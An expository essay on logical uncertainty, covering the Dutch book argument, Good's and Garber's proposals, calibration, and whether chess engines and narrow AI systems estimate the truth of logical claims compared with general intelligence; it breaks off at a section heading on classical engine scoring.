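# Logical uncertainty in narrow AI systems and in general intelligence

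## What is logical uncertainty?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, the definition of pi determines its googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), but nobody has computed that digit, so nobody knows whether it is odd. The entry on logical uncertainty at LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives 0.5 as the intuitive probability that the digit is odd.

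Most everyday uncertainty is empirical (some authors call it environmental) rather than logical. Someone who wonders whether it rained in Lima yesterday lacks a fact about the world, and no amount of thinking will supply it.

The distinction matters here because of the claim that a general reasoner can treat unsettled logical questions as uncertain in any field, while a chess engine or an object-recognition program cannot. Testing this claim requires an exact definition of logical uncertainty, and the best way to reach one is to start from a difficulty in probability theory.

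### The machine in the box

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an imaginary black box with one chute where a ball goes in and two where it might come out. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a simple job through a long chain of levers, ramps and strings.

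Suppose the box holds one of two machines. Machine 1 sends the ball left and machine 2 sends it right. If someone has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that the box holds machine 1 and 0.4 that it holds machine 2, their credence that the ball will come out on the left should also be 0.6. This uncertainty is empirical, and ordinary probability theory handles it.

With the lid off, the onlooker can see that this is machine 1. They can see every lever and know the mechanics that govern them all, but there are four thousand levers. The onlooker faces logical uncertainty because they can't say where the ball will come out, even though the answer follows from what they know. A companion paper makes the same point about software. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report*, describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but doesn't know what the program outputs.

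The onlooker could also find the answer through what looks like an ordinary experiment, by dropping a ball in and watching. The uncertainty is still logical, because running the machine is a way of doing the calculation, much as pressing the keys of a pocket calculator is. Uncertainty is logical if unlimited computation would remove it. With unlimited computation, the onlooker could work out what a fully known machine will do, but not which machine is in a closed box.

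People usually face empirical and logical uncertainty at once. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards, which is empirical uncertainty, and probably hasn't worked out everything that follows from the cards in view, which is logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein claim that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, since it arises whenever anyone thinks through the consequences of a plan or the implications of an observation.

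### Why probability theory leaves no room for it

With the lid off, the onlooker would like to express a hunch as a probability, such as 0.7 that the ball will come out on the left, but the standard rules of probability forbid this. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) states those rules for sentences. A sentence that logic alone makes true has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0. If one sentence entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities.

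The second rule causes the problem. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic that a proof uses, joined into one sentence, and let C be the proof's conclusion.

1. The reasoner is certain of the axioms, so P(A) = 1.
2. A entails C.
3. By the second rule, P(C) is at least as large as P(A), so P(C) is at least 1.
4. No probability exceeds 1, so P(C) = 1.

The argument holds however long the proof is, and whether or not anyone has found it. It also implies that the negation of C has probability 0. If A is a full description of the machine and C is "the ball comes out on the left", the onlooker must be certain of the right answer as soon as the lid comes off. The argument assumes that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

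The offending rule is hard to drop because an old argument about betting supports it. Credences are coherent when they agree with the logical relations between claims. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it won't. Exactly one of these claims must be true, so the credences should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.2. A bookmaker can exploit the gap. This person would consider 69 cents a good price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 49 cents a good price for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.18 and collect exactly one dollar, whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many of them take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality.

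Someone with credence 0.5 that the googolth digit of pi is odd will pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. If the digit is in fact even, it is even in every possible state of the world, so the ticket loses in all of them and buying it is by itself a Dutch book. By the Dutch book standard, then, anyone who is less than certain of a mathematical truth is irrational.

### What the philosophers objected to

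Ian Hacking said in 1967 that this was absurd. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (reprinted as Hacking 2012), he points out that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi could fully obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, sharpened the complaint. The Bayesian account of belief (the view that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability) treats two kinds of ignorance very differently. Not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is a misfortune. Not knowing the least prime above one million is a breach of rationality. Garber saw no reason why the second should be any worse than the first. (The prime is 1,000,003, for anyone who has been irrational until now.)

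He also had a more serious worry, which was that the idealisation spoils the theory's account of ordinary science. When Albert Einstein published his gravitational field equations in 1915, a strong argument for them was that they explained a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than half a century. Write T for the theory and e for the drift. Bayes's rule gives the probability of the theory in the light of the evidence:

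P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

Everyone was already sure of the drift, so P(e) and P(e given T) both equal 1, and the right-hand side reduces to P(T). On this calculation, the drift could not have raised anyone's confidence in the theory, but it did. The philosopher Clark Glymour had raised this problem of old evidence as an objection to the whole Bayesian programme.

Garber's diagnosis was that the drift wasn't the news. The news was that the new equations entailed it, and someone had to work that out. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen the entailment the moment he wrote the equations down, so for him there would have been nothing left to discover. This seems right to me as a matter of history only if the scientists really did start out unsure of the entailment, which

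Garber left for further study. Glymour told him after a talk that the facts of the Einstein case agree with the analysis.

### Good's repair, and a prime number

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the simplest fix. The usual rule gives C probability 1, given A, whenever A entails C. Good's version does so only once the reasoner has seen that A entails C. Until then, the probability can take any value and can change as the reasoner thinks. Good later called this changing number a dynamic probability, and wrote about it with computer chess in mind.

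Someone asked whether 10¹⁰⁰ + 267 is prime can start with a credence of 1/230, or 0.43%, if they have so far considered only the number's size and have no reason to think it special. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 10¹⁰⁰ is about 230.

Then they start dividing by small primes. The number ends in 7, so 2 does not divide it. This excludes half of all whole numbers of this size but no primes, so the credence doubles to 0.87%. The digits add up to 16, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide the number either. This excludes a third of the remaining candidates and no primes, which multiplies the credence by 1.5, to 1.3%. The final 7 also rules out divisibility by 5, which excludes a fifth of the remaining candidates and multiplies the credence by 1.25, to 1.6%. Once they have checked that no prime below a million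 divides the number, the credence is about 11%.

No new fact about the world has come in. The reasoner had the whole number from the start, and everything they learned was a consequence of it. (It is prime, as it happens, the first prime above 10¹⁰⁰, and a laptop can prove this quickly.)

The multiplication is only an approximation, though, because it treats divisibility by one prime as independent of divisibility by another. That is very nearly true for small primes but fails for large ones. If someone continued up to the square root of the number and found no divisor, the number would certainly be prime, but the running product would be only about 89%. Good's rule then requires a reasoner who sees what the divisions imply to assign a probability of 1.

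The factor of 2 came from dividing by one half, the reasoner's earlier credence that the number was odd. Good's rule doesn't supply this step. It is conditionalization, the standard Bayesian way of learning from evidence, applied to a fact of arithmetic instead of an observation.

Garber's criticism focused on this gap. Suppose a scientist has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis h and credence 0.3 that h and some claim e are both true. The scientist then learns that h entails e. Good's rule requires only that the two credences now be equal. The scientist could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, so the discovery could count against h, leave its credence unchanged, or support it. If e is old evidence that was already certain, the two credences were already equal, and the rule requires no change.

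His own proposal was to treat "h entails e" as one more sentence that might be true or false, give it a credence, and conditionalize on it. He worked an example in which the scientist is certain of e and has credence 0.4 in h and 0.4 in the entailment:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the scientist proves the entailment, she rules out the right-hand column. The left-hand column has a total probability of 0.4, of which 0.3 belongs to h, so her credence in h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the old evidence now supports h.

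The formal system treats "h entails e" as a single statement with no internal structure, but adds one condition: whoever is certain of h, and certain that h entails e, must be certain of e. Garber proved that credences strictly between 0 and 1 are consistent with this condition. His proof allows such credences but doesn't determine their values, so the 0.3 in the table is a stipulation. He also admitted that he could not specify in any illuminating way when a proof of entailment ought to raise confidence in a hypothesis. Later formal theories were designed to narrow down which credences a reasoner should have.

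### What becomes of the bookmaker

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds his answer to the betting argument on Hacking's. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every possible world, so whether a set of bets qualifies depends on which worlds count as possible. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which is plainly wrong. People act from a limited point of view, and a sure loss shows that they are irrational only if they could see it from that point of view. On this account, the worlds that count are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For someone who has never calculated the googolth digit of pi, these include worlds where it is odd and worlds where it is even. The 49-cent ticket wins in some of these worlds, so it is no longer a Dutch book, whereas the rain tickets are still one because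 they lose in all of them.

Pettigrew gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to find out whether the formula ((p → q) → p) → p is always true. The student fills in the table's four rows, gets "true" each time, and grows steadily more confident. It would be strange to call the student irrational for having been unsure at row two. In this picture, filling in a row rules out possibilities, just as looking out of the window does.

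This may excuse too much, since a lazy reasoner could escape all criticism by never ruling anything out. Pettigrew uses Good's theorem about the value of information to say when people deserve blame for their logical ignorance. He requires full logical omniscience only of ideal agents, who have unlimited computing power and memory, and this seems right.

Some of the worlds on the list are impossible, which leads to a puzzle described on LessWrong. Suppose the digit is even. Then "the digit is odd" is a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. With a credence of 0.5 in the contradiction, the bet would seem to be worth half a billion dollars. But to get from "the digit is odd" to the billion dollars, the bettor would need a proof that the digit is even, and anyone who had that proof would no longer have a credence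 of 0.5. Soares and Fallenstein describe a similarly limited reasoner, which can entertain any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discards it on finding a contradiction.

### Fuzzy logic and doubts about the axioms

Fuzzy logic, which newcomers often confuse with logical uncertainty, also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but as degrees of truth. "This room is warm" might be 0.6 true, because warmth has no sharp boundary. "This number is prime" is either true or false, and the 0.43% measures someone's confidence that it is true.

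Hosni and Landes give a short proof that credences and fuzzy truth values follow different rules. In fuzzy logic, the value of "X and Y" depends only on the values of X and Y. Suppose credences worked the same way, and our credence is 0.5 that a certain digit of pi is odd and 0.5 that it is even. Then "odd and odd" would have to get the same credence as "odd and even". But "odd and odd" just means "odd", which has credence 0.5, and "odd and even" is impossible, so it has credence 0.

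Logical uncertainty also differs from doubt about the axioms. A mathematician might have a credence of 0.95 in some axiom. Ordinary probability theory allows this, and it gives every consequence of the axiom a probability of at least 0.95. But it leaves no room for doubt about whether something is a consequence. Pettigrew similarly distinguishes being unsure which logic is correct from being unsure what follows in a logic one accepts. He writes about the second, which is also the subject here.

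Kurt Gödel showed that there are also sentences of arithmetic that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. More computing can't settle these sentences from those axioms. Whether a given number is prime is never such a question, because a finite calculation always settles it.

### Calibration

Calibration concerns how well credences match the truth, whereas coherence concerns how they fit together. A reasoner is calibrated if, among the claims it gives probability p, about a fraction p turn out to be true. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them.

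The same test works for arithmetic. Suppose a reasoner assigns each of 23,000 consecutive whole numbers near 10¹⁰⁰ a credence of 1/230 of being prime. About a hundred of them will be prime, so the credences are well calibrated. They are all still incoherent in the strict sense, which requires a credence of 1 for each prime and 0 for every other number. A limited reasoner can make its credences consistent only with the logical relations it has noticed.

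Coherence of that limited kind is easy to achieve. Someone who gives each of the 23,000 numbers a 0.9 chance of being prime and a 0.1 chance of not being prime has credences that sum to 1 for every number, but is wrong about nearly all of them. Good calibration can be easy too. A reasoner who gives 0 to every even number on the list and 0.87% to every odd one is no better calibrated than the one who gave every number 0.43%, but knows much more about which numbers are worth testing.

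## What exactly is the claimed difference, and what would count as evidence for it?

A two-line computer program could assign every even number near 10¹⁰⁰ a probability of 0 of being prime and every odd number a probability of 0.87%. It would be as well calibrated as a person who followed the same rule. If running this program counts as treating a logical claim as uncertain, then almost no system is too simple to do so, and the claim that it requires general intelligence is false. Anyone who thinks it doesn't count has to explain what the program lacks.

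### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes such programs as better than humans at chess but unable to apply their abilities to unrelated problems, because they lack both the data and the architecture for other domains. An object recogniser, which gives a photograph a label such as "dog" or "bus", is narrow in the same way.

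A general system can take on problems in many domains, including ones nobody prepared it for. The LessWrong entry *general intelligence* uses humans as an example, since they worked out special relativity and learned to engineer skyscrapers although nobody is born able to do either. On this definition, an artificial general intelligence could also learn domains "it had no inkling of when it was switched on". The definition depends on the capacity to learn rather than on present knowledge. Deep Blue played chess superbly and a newborn can't play at all, but the child can grow up to learn law or carpentry, while no amount of exposure would have taught Deep Blue either one.

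The entry also cautions against defining general intelligence by a theory of how it works. If "general" meant "able to handle logical uncertainty in any field", the claim would be true by definition, and examining a chess engine would be unnecessary.

Generality comes in degrees. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with chess. Humans can't learn to play as well as the best chess programs, at least within the time limits of a game, so human intelligence isn't universal, but it is still vastly more general than Deep Blue's.

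Some systems are hard to classify as narrow or general. DeepMind used one learning procedure to train AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. Each trained player is about as narrow as Deep Blue, while the learning procedure is less narrow. A claim about what narrow systems lack has to specify whether it concerns the trained player or the procedure. The obvious choice is the trained player, since it has to choose a move in a given position.

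According to the blog post *desystemize 5*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists the idea that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence as a common fallacy about AI. This seems to conflict with treating generality as a matter of degree, but both views can be right. Systems can differ by degrees in how many fields they cover, even if making a chess program stronger doesn't widen its coverage.

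### The argument and its gaps

Written out as premises, the claim looks like this:

1. People treat unsettled logical claims as uncertain.
2. They do so in any domain.
3. Chess engines and object recognisers do not do this.
4. So general intelligence includes an ability that narrow systems lack.

The main problem is that the word "this" in line 3 is ambiguous. If it means treating at least one logical claim as uncertain, then the premise would be refuted by a single engine that has a reasonable estimate of who is winning and some sensitivity to how reliable that estimate is.

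If it instead means treating logical claims as uncertain in any domain, the premise is easy to defend but nearly trivial. A chess engine has no credences about prime numbers because it doesn't deal with prime numbers at all. The same argument would make memory a special ability of general intelligence, since people remember facts about everything and an engine stores only facts about chess, even though engines have memory too.

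A supporter can make a claim that is neither false nor empty in a couple of ways. They could say that engines have estimates but poor ones, because the numbers are inconsistent with each other or because the engine can't use them to decide what to analyze next. Or they could say that people have a single skill for handling unsettled claims, which they carry from arithmetic to chess to tax law, and which a narrow system could lack. If people instead learn to judge unsettled claims separately in each field, their wide range is only a collection of narrow abilities, and an engine could have one of them. Evidence about transfer, meaning the use in one domain of a skill acquired in another, would distinguish these possibilities.

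"Any domain" is also too broad. Someone who has never heard of manifolds has no opinion about an unproved theorem on them, so the premise can only cover domains that a person understands well enough to grasp the question.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. People differ from chess engines in more than generality. For instance, they also have language and schooling, and either might explain why they can consider a claim without having settled whether it is true. To attribute this ability to generality itself, we would want to study general systems that aren't people, and until recently there were none.

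### What supporters have written

The closest thing to a published defence is *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) by Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time. It responds to twelve anonymous reviewers whom the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, had asked to assess three MIRI papers. Soares expects any artificial general intelligence to face problems that it can solve only by managing uncertainty under what he calls "heavy deductive limitations".

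Soares doesn't expect such a system to reason by proving theorems, and he writes that practical advanced systems will almost certainly not be logic-based. MIRI worked with sentences of formal logic because mathematicians already had good tools for them, which made them the simplest setting for a toy model of a reasoner that can't deduce everything. This bears on line 3 of the argument. An engine won't contain the sentence "White wins from here", but on Soares's account logical uncertainty doesn't consist of such sentences, so their absence doesn't show that the engine lacks it.

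A year later, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his doubts about MIRI's research programme in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Soares made a similar statement in the comments, replying that any system which reasons realistically about the physical world will have to reason under both logical and empirical uncertainty.

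Both statements say that general systems need to handle logical uncertainty, but neither says that narrow systems don't. They support something like the first two lines of the argument, extended from people to machines, but don't address the third.

Soares does contrast chess and vision with general intelligence elsewhere, in the MIRI essay *MIRI's Approach* (2015), but he draws a different distinction there. He divides the open problems of AI into those people could solve with unlimited computing power and those they couldn't solve even then.

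Chess is one of the solvable problems. Soares illustrates this with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a man inside. Poe reasoned that every step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". The automaton did have a man inside, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards from the results.

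Vision is solvable in the same sense, if someone supplies an indestructible box that displays pictures and questions about them, and scores the answers. A vast computer could treat every possible program, up to some size, as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the programs that conflicted with the scores so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that remained, and use their predictions to choose the answers expected to score best.

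For contrast, Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would do this. It would have to build a model of the world, identify the carbon atoms in it, and keep track of them even after the model is revised to show that atoms consist of smaller things. The computer can read the score that each hypothesis about the box predicts, but it can't search the hypothesis itself for diamonds.

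If anything, this counts against the idea that logical uncertainty separates general agents from chess programs. Unlimited computation would solve chess completely, so given the rules and the pieces in view, a real program's remaining uncertainty about a position is entirely logical. Soares himself mentions that practical chess programs can't generate the full tree of possible games and depend heavily on rules of thumb and approximation. The diamond problem is hard for a further reason, which no amount of computation would remove.

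### "Every search problem"

*Applications of logical uncertainty*, a discussion on LessWrong, states the opposing view bluntly. The opening post describes a problem from its writer's own work on predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a long chain of atoms that crumples into a particular shape. Chemists can determine the order of the atoms, and physicists know the forces between them, so the shape follows from what people already know. But an exact simulation would never finish, so researchers take X-ray readings of the protein to learn something they could in principle have calculated.

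A reader replied that such distant examples are unnecessary because "every search problem in AI is an instance of logical uncertainty", and search methods are ways of coping with it. In search, a program knows the rules for moving between states and has to find a state with some desired property, such as checkmate or the end of a maze. The rules already determine the answer, but the program hasn't worked it out yet. A commenter on Dewey's post similarly describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as being all about logical uncertainty over calculations that would take too much computing to carry out.

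Teachers often describe games like chess and Go as having no uncertainty. For example, a set of machine-learning slides from the University of Toronto introduces methods for two-player games with finitely many states and "no uncertainty". This is correct in the sense the lecturers intend, since chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards. But "uncertainty" here covers only the empirical kind, so a player who has no idea who is winning still counts as having no uncertainty.

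Soares suggests in his own comments that the whole AI problem "can be thought of as a particular logical uncertainty problem", which fits the forum reply better than it fits the argument for a divide. Let f be a function that takes an agent's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the agent takes it. The agent has to find an action that makes f large. Since f is a fixed mathematical function, its values for all actions are already settled, but the agent can't compute them all.

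A chess program faces a small version of the same problem. Its actions are the legal moves, and f returns 1 for a move that wins under perfect play, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The program must find a move with a high value of f without being able to calculate f. On this view, the difference between a chess engine and a general agent is how large and difficult the function is.

The forum reply proves less than it seems to, because a program can face logical uncertainty without representing it. For example, a program can solve Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. It writes a digit in a square, carries on until it hits a contradiction, then goes back and tries the next digit. The printed numbers already determine the solution, so the program is searching for the answer to an unsettled logical question. It resolves that uncertainty without ever rating one digit as more likely than another.

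The original poster made a similar point in answering the reply, conceding that search is a case of logical uncertainty but adding that nobody has to represent it with probabilities. Another participant thought that probability, or something much like it, must be the right way to deal with any uncertainty, even if programs only have the resources to approximate it. That may be so, but it is a view about how programs should work, and whether a particular program does work that way depends on what is inside it.

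### Six working tests

The literature has no standard test of whether a system treats a logical claim as uncertain. The six tests in this table are improvised from the definitions of logical uncertainty, calibration and coherence, and no published source supports them.

| Test | What the system must do | Something that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Graded estimates | Rate unsettled claims between certainly false and certainly true, and rate likelier ones higher | The trial-and-error Sudoku solver |
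| Revision by computation | Improve its ratings by calculating further, with no new data | A memorised list of ratings |
| Calibration | Turn out right about 70% of the time on claims it rates at 0.7 | A rule that gives every large number a 0.9 chance of being prime |
| Coherence | Make its ratings agree with the logical relations it has noticed | A person who is 60% sure a number is prime and 60% sure it isn't |
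| Choosing what to compute | Direct its effort to where it is likeliest to improve a decision | A program that examines every move to the same depth |
| Range of claims | Do these things for many kinds of claim, including unfamiliar ones | A program that can only rate whole numbers for primality |

The two-line program from the start of this section meets the criteria of graded estimates and calibration but not revision by computation, because it would give the same answer after a year of running. That is probably why it seems such a poor candidate. A person who divides by 3, then 5, then 7, and raises a credence each time does revise by computation, but a program of perhaps ten lines could do the same.

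The test of graded estimates is stricter than the everyday idea of uncertainty. In *Can machines be uncertain?* (2026), the philosopher Luis Rosa gives the example of Maria, a young student who knows that the solar system has eight planets but hasn't learned what they are. When her teacher asks which is the largest, Maria understands the question and is uncertain of the answer, yet she has no credence that it is Jupiter, because she has never heard of Jupiter. Rosa thinks a program can be in a comparable state if it stores a question it has failed to answer and keeps working with that question. So a system that fails the test of graded estimates might still be uncertain in a weaker sense, though the argument about general intelligence is usually about a stronger one.

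To test for revision by computation, an experimenter holds the input fixed and varies the time allowed. The ratings have to improve as well as change, because a number that varied at random while a program ran would also change without new data, but it would be useless.

Calibration is harder to check than it looks, because a program's probability can refer to a different claim from the one being tested. "White wins from this position" might mean that White wins if both sides play perfectly, which is a logical claim, or that White will beat a tired opponent this afternoon, which is largely an empirical one. A program could be perfectly calibrated about the results of actual games and badly calibrated about perfect play.

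On coherence, Soares points out that anyone can set up a probability distribution with one variable named after a sentence and another named after its negation, without connecting the two. The names are then only labels, and the distribution doesn't help anyone reason about the sentence. A number is an estimate of a particular claim partly because of how it changes with the numbers for related claims.

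A program's design can guarantee some kinds of coherence. Many image recognisers, for example, have a final step that rescales their outputs for "dog", "bus" and the other labels to sum to 1, whatever the picture. A harder check compares credences across different inputs. Suppose it is White's turn. If a particular move leads to a won position, the present position is won too, since White can play that move. The credence that the present position is won should therefore be at least as high as the credence for the position after any one of White's moves. A program that rates a position at 0.6 and the position after its own best move at 0.8 is incoherent, which is an obvious reason to raise the 0.6.

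Choosing what to compute is where an estimate earns its keep. Suppose a player rates move A as 60% likely to win, move B as 55% and move C as 1%, treats the three as independent, and has time to work out the truth about either B or C. With no further thought, the player picks A and has a 0.6 chance of a winning move. If the player works out B, there is a 0.55 chance of finding a certain win, and otherwise A is still available:

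0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82

The same calculation for C gives 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.604. Investigating B is worth 0.22 and investigating C is worth 0.004, so B should be investigated first, and C isn't worth investigating if the resources used in thinking are worth more than 0.004. The value of computation is each of these figures minus the value of those resources. Nobody could calculate it from a list that only marked moves as "not yet settled". This test shows better than the others whether a system uses its uncertainty or only represents it.

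Narrow systems fail the test of range of claims almost by definition, so we learn little from their failure unless human range reflects more than separate competence in each field. An informative study would take people who judge unsettled claims well in one area and compare them with other people in a second area that both groups know equally little about. If the first group did better, there would be some reason to believe in a single skill. Otherwise, human range would look more like a large collection of separate skills.

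People should have to take the same tests as machines. It would be unfair to mark an engine down for incoherence while giving people credit for a vague sense that a theorem is probably true. But a rough ordering is enough for graded estimates, so a mathematician who says "almost certainly" should not have to give a precise probability.

### Is a number inside a program a belief?

Even if an engine did well on the first five tests, a critic could object that it has no uncertainty, only numbers that its builders find convenient to read as probabilities. *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, makes roughly this argument. It classes the systems that play games and recognise faces as "still forms of reckoning" because they only manipulate representations that someone has presented to them.

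In his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. The opponent could work from the physics of its circuits, but that would take far too long. Working from its design, by reading and tracing the program, is nearly as impractical if the program is good. The practical way is to suppose that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make the most sensible move given those goals and that knowledge. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs, and claimed that treating it as if it does explains and predicts its behaviour. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour can be explained and predicted in this way.

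This makes it easy to say that engines have beliefs. It is harder to say that they have uncertain beliefs, because the stance assumes that the system is rational, and Dennett took this to include believing what follows from its other beliefs, which is logical omniscience again. Someone who applied the stance strictly to a computer that knows the rules of chess would credit it with knowing the game-theoretic value of every position, and would predict that it never makes a mistake. Dennett knew that real systems fall short of this ideal.

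To predict a chess computer's mistakes, an opponent has to treat it as fallible. Suppose a player offers a knight as bait, expecting the computer to take it because the refutation lies fifteen moves deep. The player could describe the computer as wrongly thinking that the knight is probably safe to take. This description attributes to the computer a fallible estimate of a logical claim, and it lets the player predict the move correctly. A critic can reply that "it only looks twelve moves ahead" gives the same prediction without mentioning thoughts. That reply is good when the program searches to a simple fixed limit. It is much weaker when the program uses its own ratings to decide which lines to search further, because the shortest usable account of where it looks then has to mention what it rates as promising.

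Rosa's paper is more demanding. It separates uncertainty in the information a system holds, which he calls epistemic, from uncertainty in the system itself, which he calls subjective. A person's evidence might leave open whether there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet, while the person feels completely sure that there are. The uncertainty is then only in the evidence. Conversely, Rosa imagines being unsure whether he can learn Italian despite having conclusive evidence that he can.

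Logical uncertainty looks like the Italian case, in that the reasoner has enough information to settle the question but hasn't yet done so. Rosa discusses a medical program that has been asked whether a patient has some disease and already holds everything it needs to work out the answer, but hasn't worked it out. He describes the program as explicitly uncertain while implicitly having an answer. This sense of "implicitly" is very broad, because anyone who knows the rules of chess, and could in principle work through them, would implicitly have the answer to every chess problem. The tests therefore depend on the reasoner's explicit state at a particular moment, after a particular amount of work.

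Rosa also remarks that people don't want AI systems to be uncertain about questions they have enough information to settle. This is reasonable for a short medical deduction, but for chess it is the demand that Hacking thought absurd. The rules of chess give a program enough information to settle every position, yet in most positions it would have no grounds for claiming to be certain.

Rosa's main requirement is that a state of uncertainty must function as uncertainty within the system. Suppose a program stores a claim with the number 0.9 beside it. If someone asks about the claim's negation, the stored number should lead the program to answer 0.1, not 1. Now suppose a neural network outputs 0.85 for some claim, and the larger system has a rule that anything above 0.8 counts as true. The system then draws conclusions from the claim and acts on it without allowing for the chance that it is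 false. Rosa considers saying that the network is uncertain and the larger system ignores this, but he prefers to say that the larger system isn't uncertain at all, because nothing in it functions as uncertainty.

He gives two reasons. If a part's uncertainty always belonged to the whole system, a system with one unsure part, one confident part, and a rule to trust the confident one would count as uncertain when it plainly isn't. We would also have no clear way to tell such systems from a network that jumps to conclusions internally. Rosa's preferred answer avoids both problems and is simpler.

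It may be too simple for cases where a system uses one number in several ways. A contestant who is 85% sure of an answer in a yes-or-no quiz says "yes" because the format allows nothing else, but the same contestant would refuse to bet a house on it. The "yes" doesn't show that the contestant was certain, and one would have to look at other decisions to find out. A chess engine is in the same position whenever it moves, since the rules don't allow it to play a knight move with 60% confidence. Evidence of its uncertainty would come from how it spends its time before moving. An engine that calculates for longer when its two best moves are nearly level meets Rosa's criterion that uncertainty should make a system hesitate.

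An object recogniser on its own does badly by the same standard. Rosa points out that a network that outputs confidence figures does nothing further with them. If a car slows down when the figures are low, something in the car plays the part of uncertainty, but nothing does in a phone that uses the same network to file each photograph under the top label and discards the rest of the output. Whether this uncertainty has anything to do with logic is a separate question.

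The critic's best reply is that an engine's evaluation is isolated. A person who thinks White is probably winning can use that thought for almost any purpose, such as offering a bet, consoling a friend who is playing Black, or doubting a textbook that says otherwise. An engine uses its evaluation only to choose a move. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich used this kind of isolation to distinguish beliefs from lower-level states, such as those the visual system uses to perceive depth. He held that these states aren't beliefs because, although they carry information and serve a purpose, they don't combine freely with the rest of what a person thinks.

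But a human chess player's uncertainty while looking at the board may be similar to the engine's. A grandmaster glances at a position and feels that White is better, often without being able to explain why, then looks harder at a suspicious line and changes the verdict. If a number in an engine rises and falls for similar reasons and steers the search in a similar way, it is hard to say what is missing from the engine's handling of that position. A grandmaster who never went on to bet or talk about the move would still have been unsure about it.

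The objection from isolation is a good reason not to call the engine's number a belief. But it adds little support for the argument about general intelligence that the test of range doesn't already cover, because it describes a system that can use its estimates for only one purpose. A critic who relies on it has conceded that the engine may have a graded estimate of a logical claim, and objects that the engine can do little else with that estimate.

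## Does a chess engine estimate the truth of logical claims?

A chess engine's score can estimate the truth of a logical claim only if the position has a true value, and every chess position has one. Amir and Evstigneev state in *On Zermelo's theorem* (2017) that White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Whichever of these holds is the position's game-theoretic value.

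### Why there is always a right answer

Suppose a pile of wins for White starts with every position in which Black is checkmated. A position with White to move joins the pile if at least one legal move leads to a position already in it. A position with Black to move joins if Black has a legal move and every such move leads to a position in the pile. When no more positions qualify, the pile holds every position from which White can force mate. The same procedure with the colors swapped gives a pile of wins for Black. In any position left over, neither player can force a win, so best play leads to a draw.

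The theorem is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that most modern accounts get the paper wrong. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force a win, and argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions. He didn't work backwards from the end of the game, and the three possible values were a side issue. Dénes König found a gap in the proof. László Kalmár closed it in 1928–29, in a paper that states the three-way result clearly and defines winning positions by the two rules above.

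Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, whether or not anyone has worked out which, and nobody can work it out for every position. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, gives the size of the tree of possible games as at least 10¹²³, assuming about 35 legal moves at each turn and a depth of 80 turns. Any doubt about whether a middlegame position is won is logical uncertainty, because the rules and the position already determine the answer.

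### How a classical engine reaches a score

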